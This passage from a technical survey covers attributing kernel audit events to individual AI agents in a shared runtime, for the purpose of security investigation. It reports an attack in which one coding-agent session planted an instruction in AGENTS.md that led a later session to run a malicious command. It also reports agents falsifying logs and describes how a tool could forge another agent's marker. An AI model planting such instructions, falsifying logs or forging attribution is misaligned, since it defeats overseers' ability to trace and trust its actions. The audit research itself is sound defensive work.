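| Resumption and end | Partly: end of a span | Can be added | Partly: times of operations | Covered |

The process and interval rows are the weakest because the designers of these schemes wanted to explain an application's behaviour, not label a kernel's record. A developer who already uses OpenTelemetry could fill most of the gaps with a few custom attributes: an instance identifier, the child process's PID and start time, and an entry for each switch between agents.

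### Presence in the context and influence on the output

The context field shows what the model received, but not what affected its reply. Suppose C's context contained settings.yaml when the model requested the write at e7. The model may have used a value from that file in the report, or it might have written the same report even if the file had been absent.

Logs often don't even record what was in the prompt. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes recording the input messages optional, warns that they are likely to contain sensitive information, and allows instrumentation to filter or shorten them. If customers.csv doesn't appear in a stored prompt, the investigator has to check whether it was removed from the log. Agent libOS avoids part of this problem by keeping hashes and labels instead of a second copy of the text. It also lists which objects were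 included or omitted, the reason for each choice, and whether the text was complete, condensed or cut short.

A complete list of inputs gives an upper limit on what could have influenced the model's reply, much as the conservative rule does for a process, but the limit is tighter because it applies to one instance at one moment. The list does not cover what the tool's own code does. For example, a tool that writes report.md might add a table from customers.csv without showing it to the model. An investigator would need the file reads during C's intervals to find that.

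PROV distinguishes the two claims. Separate statements that an activity used settings.yaml and that it generated report.md do not imply that report.md was derived from settings.yaml. The derivation needs its own statement. PROV does treat use as a form of influence, but in a broad sense that includes the capacity to have an effect.

To test for influence in the stronger sense, an investigator can remove the input and run the model again, as Sardianos and colleagues propose. Let *x* be the full context, *x*₋ᵢ the context without input *i*, and *y* an outcome such as "the report mentions Acme". Input *i* influenced the chance of that outcome if

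P(*y* | *x*) ≠ P(*y* | *x*₋ᵢ).

A single rerun is weak evidence because model output is partly random. If the report mentions Acme in 20 of 20 runs with settings.yaml and in none of 20 without it, the file clearly affects the output. If the counts are 12 of 20 with the file and 8 of 20 without it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. OpenTelemetry has an attribute for a request's random seed, but reusing the seed makes the same result more likely without guaranteeing it.

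The test can also miss an influence when two inputs contain the same information. If settings.yaml and a message from R both mention Acme, removing only one leaves the name in the context, so the report may not change. The investigator would have to remove both. With 50 inputs and 20 runs per test, removing each input in turn takes 1,000 model calls and removing each pair takes 24,500, so investigators would normally test only the inputs they already suspect. They would also need the original text and access to the same model, and the hashes in a minimal annotation provide neither.

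Agent libOS uses sensitivity labels to decide where data may go, and it keeps an input's label on later output even if the model appears to have ignored that input. This suits a system that has to prevent leaks, because wrongly judging that the model ignored a customer list could expose the list. But an investigator can tell from the label on report.md only that customer data was in the context. They would need a rerun or matching text to show that any of it affected the report.

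## Carrying the annotation and joining it to kernel events

The runtime in process 4100 can identify C as the source of the test request, but process 4127 runs the tests, and nothing in 4127 refers to C unless the runtime puts it there. Context propagation means passing an identifier along with the work so that whatever does the work next can record whom it acts for. The identifier needs a different carrier at each kind of boundary, and every carrier can lose it or deliver the wrong one.

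### Tasks and threads

A Python program can keep the current agent's identifier in a context variable, which can hold a different value for each task. A new task gets a copy of its creator's context, and Python restores that copy whenever the event loop resumes the task. If the runtime sets the variable when it starts R's control loop, R's code still reads R's identifier after a wait, even though C ran on the same thread in the meantime.

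The copied value is wrong when the code that creates a task doesn't belong to the agent the task will serve. In AutoGen, the runtime's delivery loop creates a new task for every message, so the runtime has to set the variable again at the start of each task. The identifier can also be wrong on shared connections, because Python's event loop normally handles incoming data in the context of the task that opened the connection. If R opened the connection at e3, a read that brings in C's reply carries R's identifier.

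Some thread hand-offs lose the variable. Python's `asyncio.to_thread` copies the context to the worker thread, but the older `run_in_executor` does not, so a tool function that reaches the pool that way finds the variable unset. This is less misleading than an old value, because the investigator can see that the agent is unknown instead of attributing the event to the wrong one. Since version 3.14, Python can start a new thread with a copy of the context of the code that started it, and builds that run Python threads in parallel do this by default. Because a pool keeps its threads for later jobs, if R's job caused the pool to start a thread, C's later jobs on that thread can carry R's identifier unless the runtime sets the identifier for each job.

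### Child processes and containers

Environment variables can carry the annotation to child processes, which inherit them by default. The runtime could start the test run with `AGENT_INSTANCE=c-21be` and `TOOL_CALL=call_22`, and the test run's workers and compilers would inherit both. The runtime should set these values in a separate copy of the environment for that child. All threads in process 4100 share one environment, so if R and C both wrote their identifiers there, C's test run could start with R's identifier.

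Any program can give its children a different environment. The `sudo` command drops most variables by default, and the system's scheduler starts its jobs with a fresh set. A shell that several agents share keeps the value it started with unless the runtime changes it before each command. A value can also last too long. The web server that C's test run left behind still has C's identifier while it answers R's requests.

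The recorder also has to capture the environment variables. Linux's audit system logs the arguments of a new program but not its environment. An eBPF recorder can read the environment when a process calls exec, though it should keep only the variables it needs, because environments often contain passwords.

Process 4203 does not inherit environment variables from process 4100, because the container services start 4203. The runtime can instead include a label such as `agent.instance=r-7f3a` in its request at e5. Docker stores the label with the container's ID. A recorder can find the container from 4203's control group and look up the label, but it must do so before Docker deletes the container and its label. Docker does not let anyone change an existing container's labels. If R hands the container over to C, the label still names R, so the runtime must log the time of the handover.

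### Remote services

A request header can carry the identifier to a remote agent. The World Wide Web Consortium's Trace Context standard defines one such header, `traceparent`, which contains a 16-byte identifier for the whole trace and an 8-byte identifier for the caller's operation. At e8, R's runtime would send this header with the request. S's runtime would log it next to S's own instance identifier and pass the trace identifier on to any server that S called. An investigator with both logs could then match the request to S's work, however many load balancers stood between the two machines.

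A service that doesn't take part in tracing ignores the header. The request still succeeds, so nobody may notice that the link is missing until they need it. A gateway may also discard headers from outside its company and start a new trace. For a long task, S has to store the identifier with the task, because R's runtime may collect the result over a different connection.

The header identifies an operation and contains no information about R. S's operator therefore learns little about the caller's agents, but an investigator needs R's log to find out which instance sent the request.

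### Files that another process reads later

A file can carry an identifier in an extended attribute, a small named value that the file system stores with the file. If the runtime put C's identifier on report.md, someone could identify the writer after the email program had read the file. The attribute survives renaming, but an ordinary `cp` does not copy it, and Git and email attachments do not preserve it. Many text editors save by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one, which can lose the attribute. If another program changes report.md in place, the attribute still contains only C's identifier.

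A separate table of files and writers works on any file system. Its entries should include a version or a time as well as the device and inode numbers, because the file system can reuse a deleted file's inode number. Copies still need a recorded link to their originals.

AgentLoupe keeps such a table in the kernel. In a test by Bao and colleagues, one session of Claude Code wrote an instruction into AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. A later session, started independently, opened the file and ran a malicious command in response to an ordinary request. The file's label connected the two sessions. AgentLoupe stored a pointer from the new prompt's number to the older prompt's number, preserving the link without merging the sessions.

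This propagation accounted for most of AgentLoupe's slowdown. Across three tasks, each run five times, AgentLoupe changed average completion time by −0.1 to 3.1% with propagation off and increased it by 4.5 to 8.0% with propagation on.

### Making a switch visible to the recorder

None of these carriers helps with e1, e2 and e7, because process 4100 performs those file operations itself. The context variable has the right value, but it is in the process's memory, which an ordinary recorder doesn't read. The runtime has to expose every switch between agents, and it can do so in several ways.

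One option is a marker call, a harmless system call whose arguments identify the agent now running. BEEP used `kill` this way to mark loop iterations. The arguments of `kill` are too small for a 128-bit identifier, so the runtime would give each instance a short number and log the full identifier once. The markers and file events then appear in the same kernel log under the same thread, so their order is enough to match them.

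The thread's name can serve the same purpose. Linux lets a thread set its own name, up to 15 characters, and the audit system includes that name in its record of each system call. If the runtime named the thread `c-21be` just before C resumed, the record of e7 would itself contain C's identifier. This needs no special recorder, though it interferes with any other use of thread names. A child process loses the name when it calls exec, because Linux replaces the name with that of the new program.

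A recorder can also attach an eBPF probe to a function that the runtime calls at each switch and read the identifier from the function's arguments. The function has to be compiled, because the interpreter runs all Python functions through the same machine instructions. A small C extension is enough. Since version 3.14, Python can call such an extension whenever the current context changes, so developers could add the probe without rewriting every place the framework resumes an agent.

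The recorder can then store the identifier with the thread's data in the kernel and copy it into every event on that thread. Agent-Warden already uses Linux's per-thread storage, but Cui and colleagues designed it to look up only the main thread's entry. A recorder for process 4100 would need an entry for each thread and have to update it at every switch. It could also copy the entry to a child process at fork. Process 4127 would then receive C's identifier even if some program cleared its environment, and it could not change the identifier by editing its own environment variables.

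The markers should add little overhead for agents that mostly wait. If a process switches between agents 2,000 times a second and each marker takes 2 microseconds, the markers use 0.4% of one processor core. Missing labels are a bigger problem. A compiled library may run its own threads outside Python's contexts, and a file that such a thread reads has no label unless the library's developers add one.

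### The joining algorithm

Each kernel event has a host, a PID with a process start time, a thread and a time. An investigator can join the events to the annotations like this:

1. Find the annotated process with the same host, PID and start time.
2. Select the activity intervals on the event's thread that cover its time or, if the markers are in the kernel's log, the latest marker on that thread. Attribute the event to the agent or agents named there.
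3. If the process has no intervals of its own, follow it up to the event that started it and use that event's agent. A tool-call entry with the child's PID and start time confirms the link and supplies the request behind it.
4. If the process belongs to a container, use the agent that held the container at that time.
5. Connect work on other machines by matching the request identifier in both logs.
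6. Give every remaining event its candidate set, plus the runtime.

A more specific record should override a more general one. For example, step 3 attributes all of the leftover web server's actions to C, but if the server logged R's identifier with a request, the work on that request belongs to R. When two equally specific records name different agents, the investigator should note the conflict and keep both names.

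Matching by time requires care if the intervals are in the runtime's own log. Suppose the times can be wrong by up to *ε* and the thread switches between agents *σ* times a second. An event can then fall on the wrong side of a switch during a fraction of the time of up to

2*εσ*.

With 200 switches a second, a log accurate to a millisecond leaves up to 40% of the time ambiguous, compared with 0.04% for one accurate to a microsecond. The share of ambiguous events may be higher, because an agent often opens a file immediately after it resumes. Markers in the kernel's own log avoid this problem.

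With the records for R and C from the previous section, the algorithm gives the following results:

| Event | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| e1: read customers.csv | R's interval and call_11 | R |
| e2: read settings.yaml | C's interval and call_21 | C |
| e3: exchange with the model service | Overlapping intervals | R and C, with no division of the data between them |
| e4: start process 4127 | C's interval and call_22 | C, also for 4127 and its descendants |
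| e5: ask for a container | R's interval and call_12 | R, for container k-58 |
| e6: write result.json | 4203's control group and the entry for k-58 | R, if R alone held the container |
| e7: write report.md | C's interval and call_23 | C |
| e8: contact S | R's interval and request q-55 | R, with S's work attached only if S logged q-55 |

Every event except e3 now has a single agent. In e3, one system call may carry data for both agents. Tracing S's part in e8 depends on another operator. If S ignored the request identifier, the investigator knows that R made a request but not what S did as a result.

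Missing annotations make the result less specific, but not false. Without a record of the switches, for example, e7 can be narrowed down only to P, R, C or the runtime. The tool-call entry for call_23 might still identify C if no other agent wrote report.md around the same time.

### Applications that disclose lineage in PASSv2

Combining an application's account with the system's predates language-model agents. In *Layering in Provenance Systems* (2009), Muniswamy-Reddy, Braun and colleagues describe PASSv2, a modified Linux system that recorded lineage at the kernel and also accepted lineage from applications. They rejected the simpler plan of letting each layer keep its own records and matching them by name afterwards, because some objects, such as browser sessions, have no name in the file system to match.

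An application uses PASSv2 through six calls. It calls `pass_mkobj` to create an object for something the kernel does not track, such as a browser session. It calls `pass_write` to send data together with its lineage, so that the two stay consistent. The kernel adds its own record that the process wrote the file. `pass_read` returns the contents of a file along with its exact version. Every object has a number that the system never reuses.

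One case closely resembles process 4100. Researchers at Iowa State University used a Python script to plot how cracks heat up under vibration. The script read every data file from about 400 experiments to decide which ones to use, so the kernel's record linked each plot to all the files. Wrappers around the script's Python functions recorded which documents contributed to a plot but not which files the documents came from. With both records, Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues could trace a plot to the files that contributed to it and to those files' history.

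An agent runtime could use the same calls. It would create one object for R and another for C, and name C's object as a source when it wrote report.md. Two of the calls fit agents particularly well:

- `pass_reviveobj` lets an application return to an old object, as the runtime would need to do when process 5230 resumes R's run. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues added the call after they found that Firefox restores its sessions when it restarts.
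- `pass_sync` saves an object's lineage even if no file depends on it yet. Without this call, PASSv2 might never save the record of an agent that only sent messages to a remote service.

On a local disk, PASSv2 added 0.7 to 23.1% to the running time of five workloads. The highest figure came from applying a long series of source-code patches, which involves many small file operations. The lineage and its indexes took up as much as 18.4% of the space used by the data. These figures include all the kernel's recording, so we cannot tell from them how much the application's part added.

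The harder problem was getting applications to disclose enough. The Python wrappers could intercept function calls but not built-in operators such as addition, so lineage was lost whenever a script combined values with them. In Firefox, separate parts of the code load pages and write files, and connecting them took substantial re-engineering. An agent framework may have the same split between the code that tracks which agent is running and the code that opens files. Carata, Sohan and colleagues (2013), in *IPAPI*, attribute most of the limitations of such interfaces to the difficulty of integrating lineage from different sources, layers and levels of detail.

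### Merging existing logs in OmegaLog

Many programs already log what they are doing, and those messages may be usable without changing the program. In *OmegaLog*, Hassan, Noureddine and colleagues (2020) examined 79 long-running applications and found that 64 logged useful messages inside their main event-handling loops. Most of the other 15 had a graphical interface.

OmegaLog works in three stages:

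1. Before the program runs, OmegaLog analyses its compiled code to find the templates of its log messages and the orders in which they can appear.
2. While the program runs, a kernel module intercepts each write to a log and adds the PID, thread and time. OmegaLog then puts the message into the same log as the kernel's events.
3. During an investigation, OmegaLog matches the messages to the templates and uses them to divide the process's events into units. It attaches the messages to the graph.

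In one constructed case, a badly configured file server had let someone download sensitive files. The kernel's graph linked the files to many connections. OmegaLog narrowed these to one address and used the server's messages to identify the user account. Execution partitioning alone could have separated the connections but would not have named the user. An investigator who wants to name C, not just separate C's events from R's, needs information like that in the server's messages.

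Hassan and colleagues tested OmegaLog on 18 applications. It recovered at least 95% of the message templates in 12 of them, but only 64% in the database PostgreSQL and 31% in the download program wget. OmegaLog slowed the applications that logged inside their loops by 4% on average. Hassan and colleagues checked the graphs for their attack cases by hand, so the evaluation gives no general error rate.

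OmegaLog's partitioning would probably fail on process 4100 for much the same reason as BEEP's. If a program interleaves several requests and logs a message only at the end of each, OmegaLog can't match events to messages. Its analysis of compiled code also covers only programs written in C or C++, and the agent framework is written in Python.

Adding the thread and time to each message could still work, but only if the thread that does the work also writes the message. Tracing libraries commonly collect finished records in memory and send them in batches from a background thread. OmegaLog would then attach every record to that background thread, perhaps several seconds late. The runtime avoids this by putting the thread and time of the work in the record itself. Irshad and colleagues also object that the programmer decides when a message appears, so a message next to an event in the log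 may be unrelated to it. For example, an agent runtime that logs "writing report.md" before it waits for approval could leave that message far from the write.

### Checking the annotation against the kernel's record

The application supplies the annotations, and an investigator can check some of them against the kernel's record. An annotation may be wrong because the runtime contains a mistake or because an agent falsified the log, as agents did in parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated.

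The possible outcomes of a comparison are:

| Annotation | Kernel's record | What an investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| C ran a command | No matching process | The command never ran, or the recorder missed it |
| No entry | 4100 started a process | An agent or the runtime started a process without reporting it |
| C read settings.yaml | 4100 read a different file at that time | The entry is wrong about the file or the time |
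| C wrote report.md | 4100 wrote report.md | Somebody in 4100 wrote it, and C is consistent with the record |

The comparison in the first row works only for commands that need a new process. If the runtime sends a command to an open shell, the investigator has to look for a child of the shell, and some shell commands create no process. The recorder may also have lost the event, or an attacker may have removed it. *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* reports that existing audit systems left new entries unprotected for a time, during which an attacker who took over the machine could change them. A missing process is therefore a reason to investigate further and does not prove that the annotation is false.

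An unreported process is stronger evidence because the kernel recorded something that happened. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues similarly argue that malicious software that takes over a browser must also compromise the operating system to hide that it was ever on the computer.

The last row is the weak one. Suppose a tool running for R sets the marker to C and then overwrites report.md. The kernel records a marker for C and then a write by process 4100, exactly as it would if C had written the file. Checking the kernel's record against the annotations cannot separate the two cases, because they agree in both.

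A digital signature would not help if the runtime kept the signing key in process 4100, where R's tool could use it too. A record from outside the process, such as the model provider's log, might help. If that log contains a request for call_23 in C's conversation, it supports the claim that C asked for the write. But R's tool could have copied the identifier, and a tool's code can write a file that no model asked for.

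An annotation's reliability thus depends on how well the runtime is protected from code that the agents can influence. Hassan and colleagues assume that application logs are intact and that the program runs as its developers wrote it. Cui and colleagues treat the whole agent framework as untrusted and rely on the kernel. *Agent libOS* trusts the runtime and the Python interpreter but not model output or code that an agent generates. For process 4100, that division of trust is reasonable only if generated code runs outside the process, because code inside it can change both the context variable and the log.

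Separate processes make a false name detectable in many cases. If R runs in process 4101 and sends a marker naming C, the recorder can compare the marker with P's entry, which shows that P started 4101 for R, and then reject the marker or report a conflict. Environment variables can be checked the same way. If a process that C started has R's identifier in its environment, the kernel's record of its parent contradicts the label, unless R asked C to run the command. Both checks rely on P's entry, so P, or whatever program starts the agents, must be outside the agents' control.
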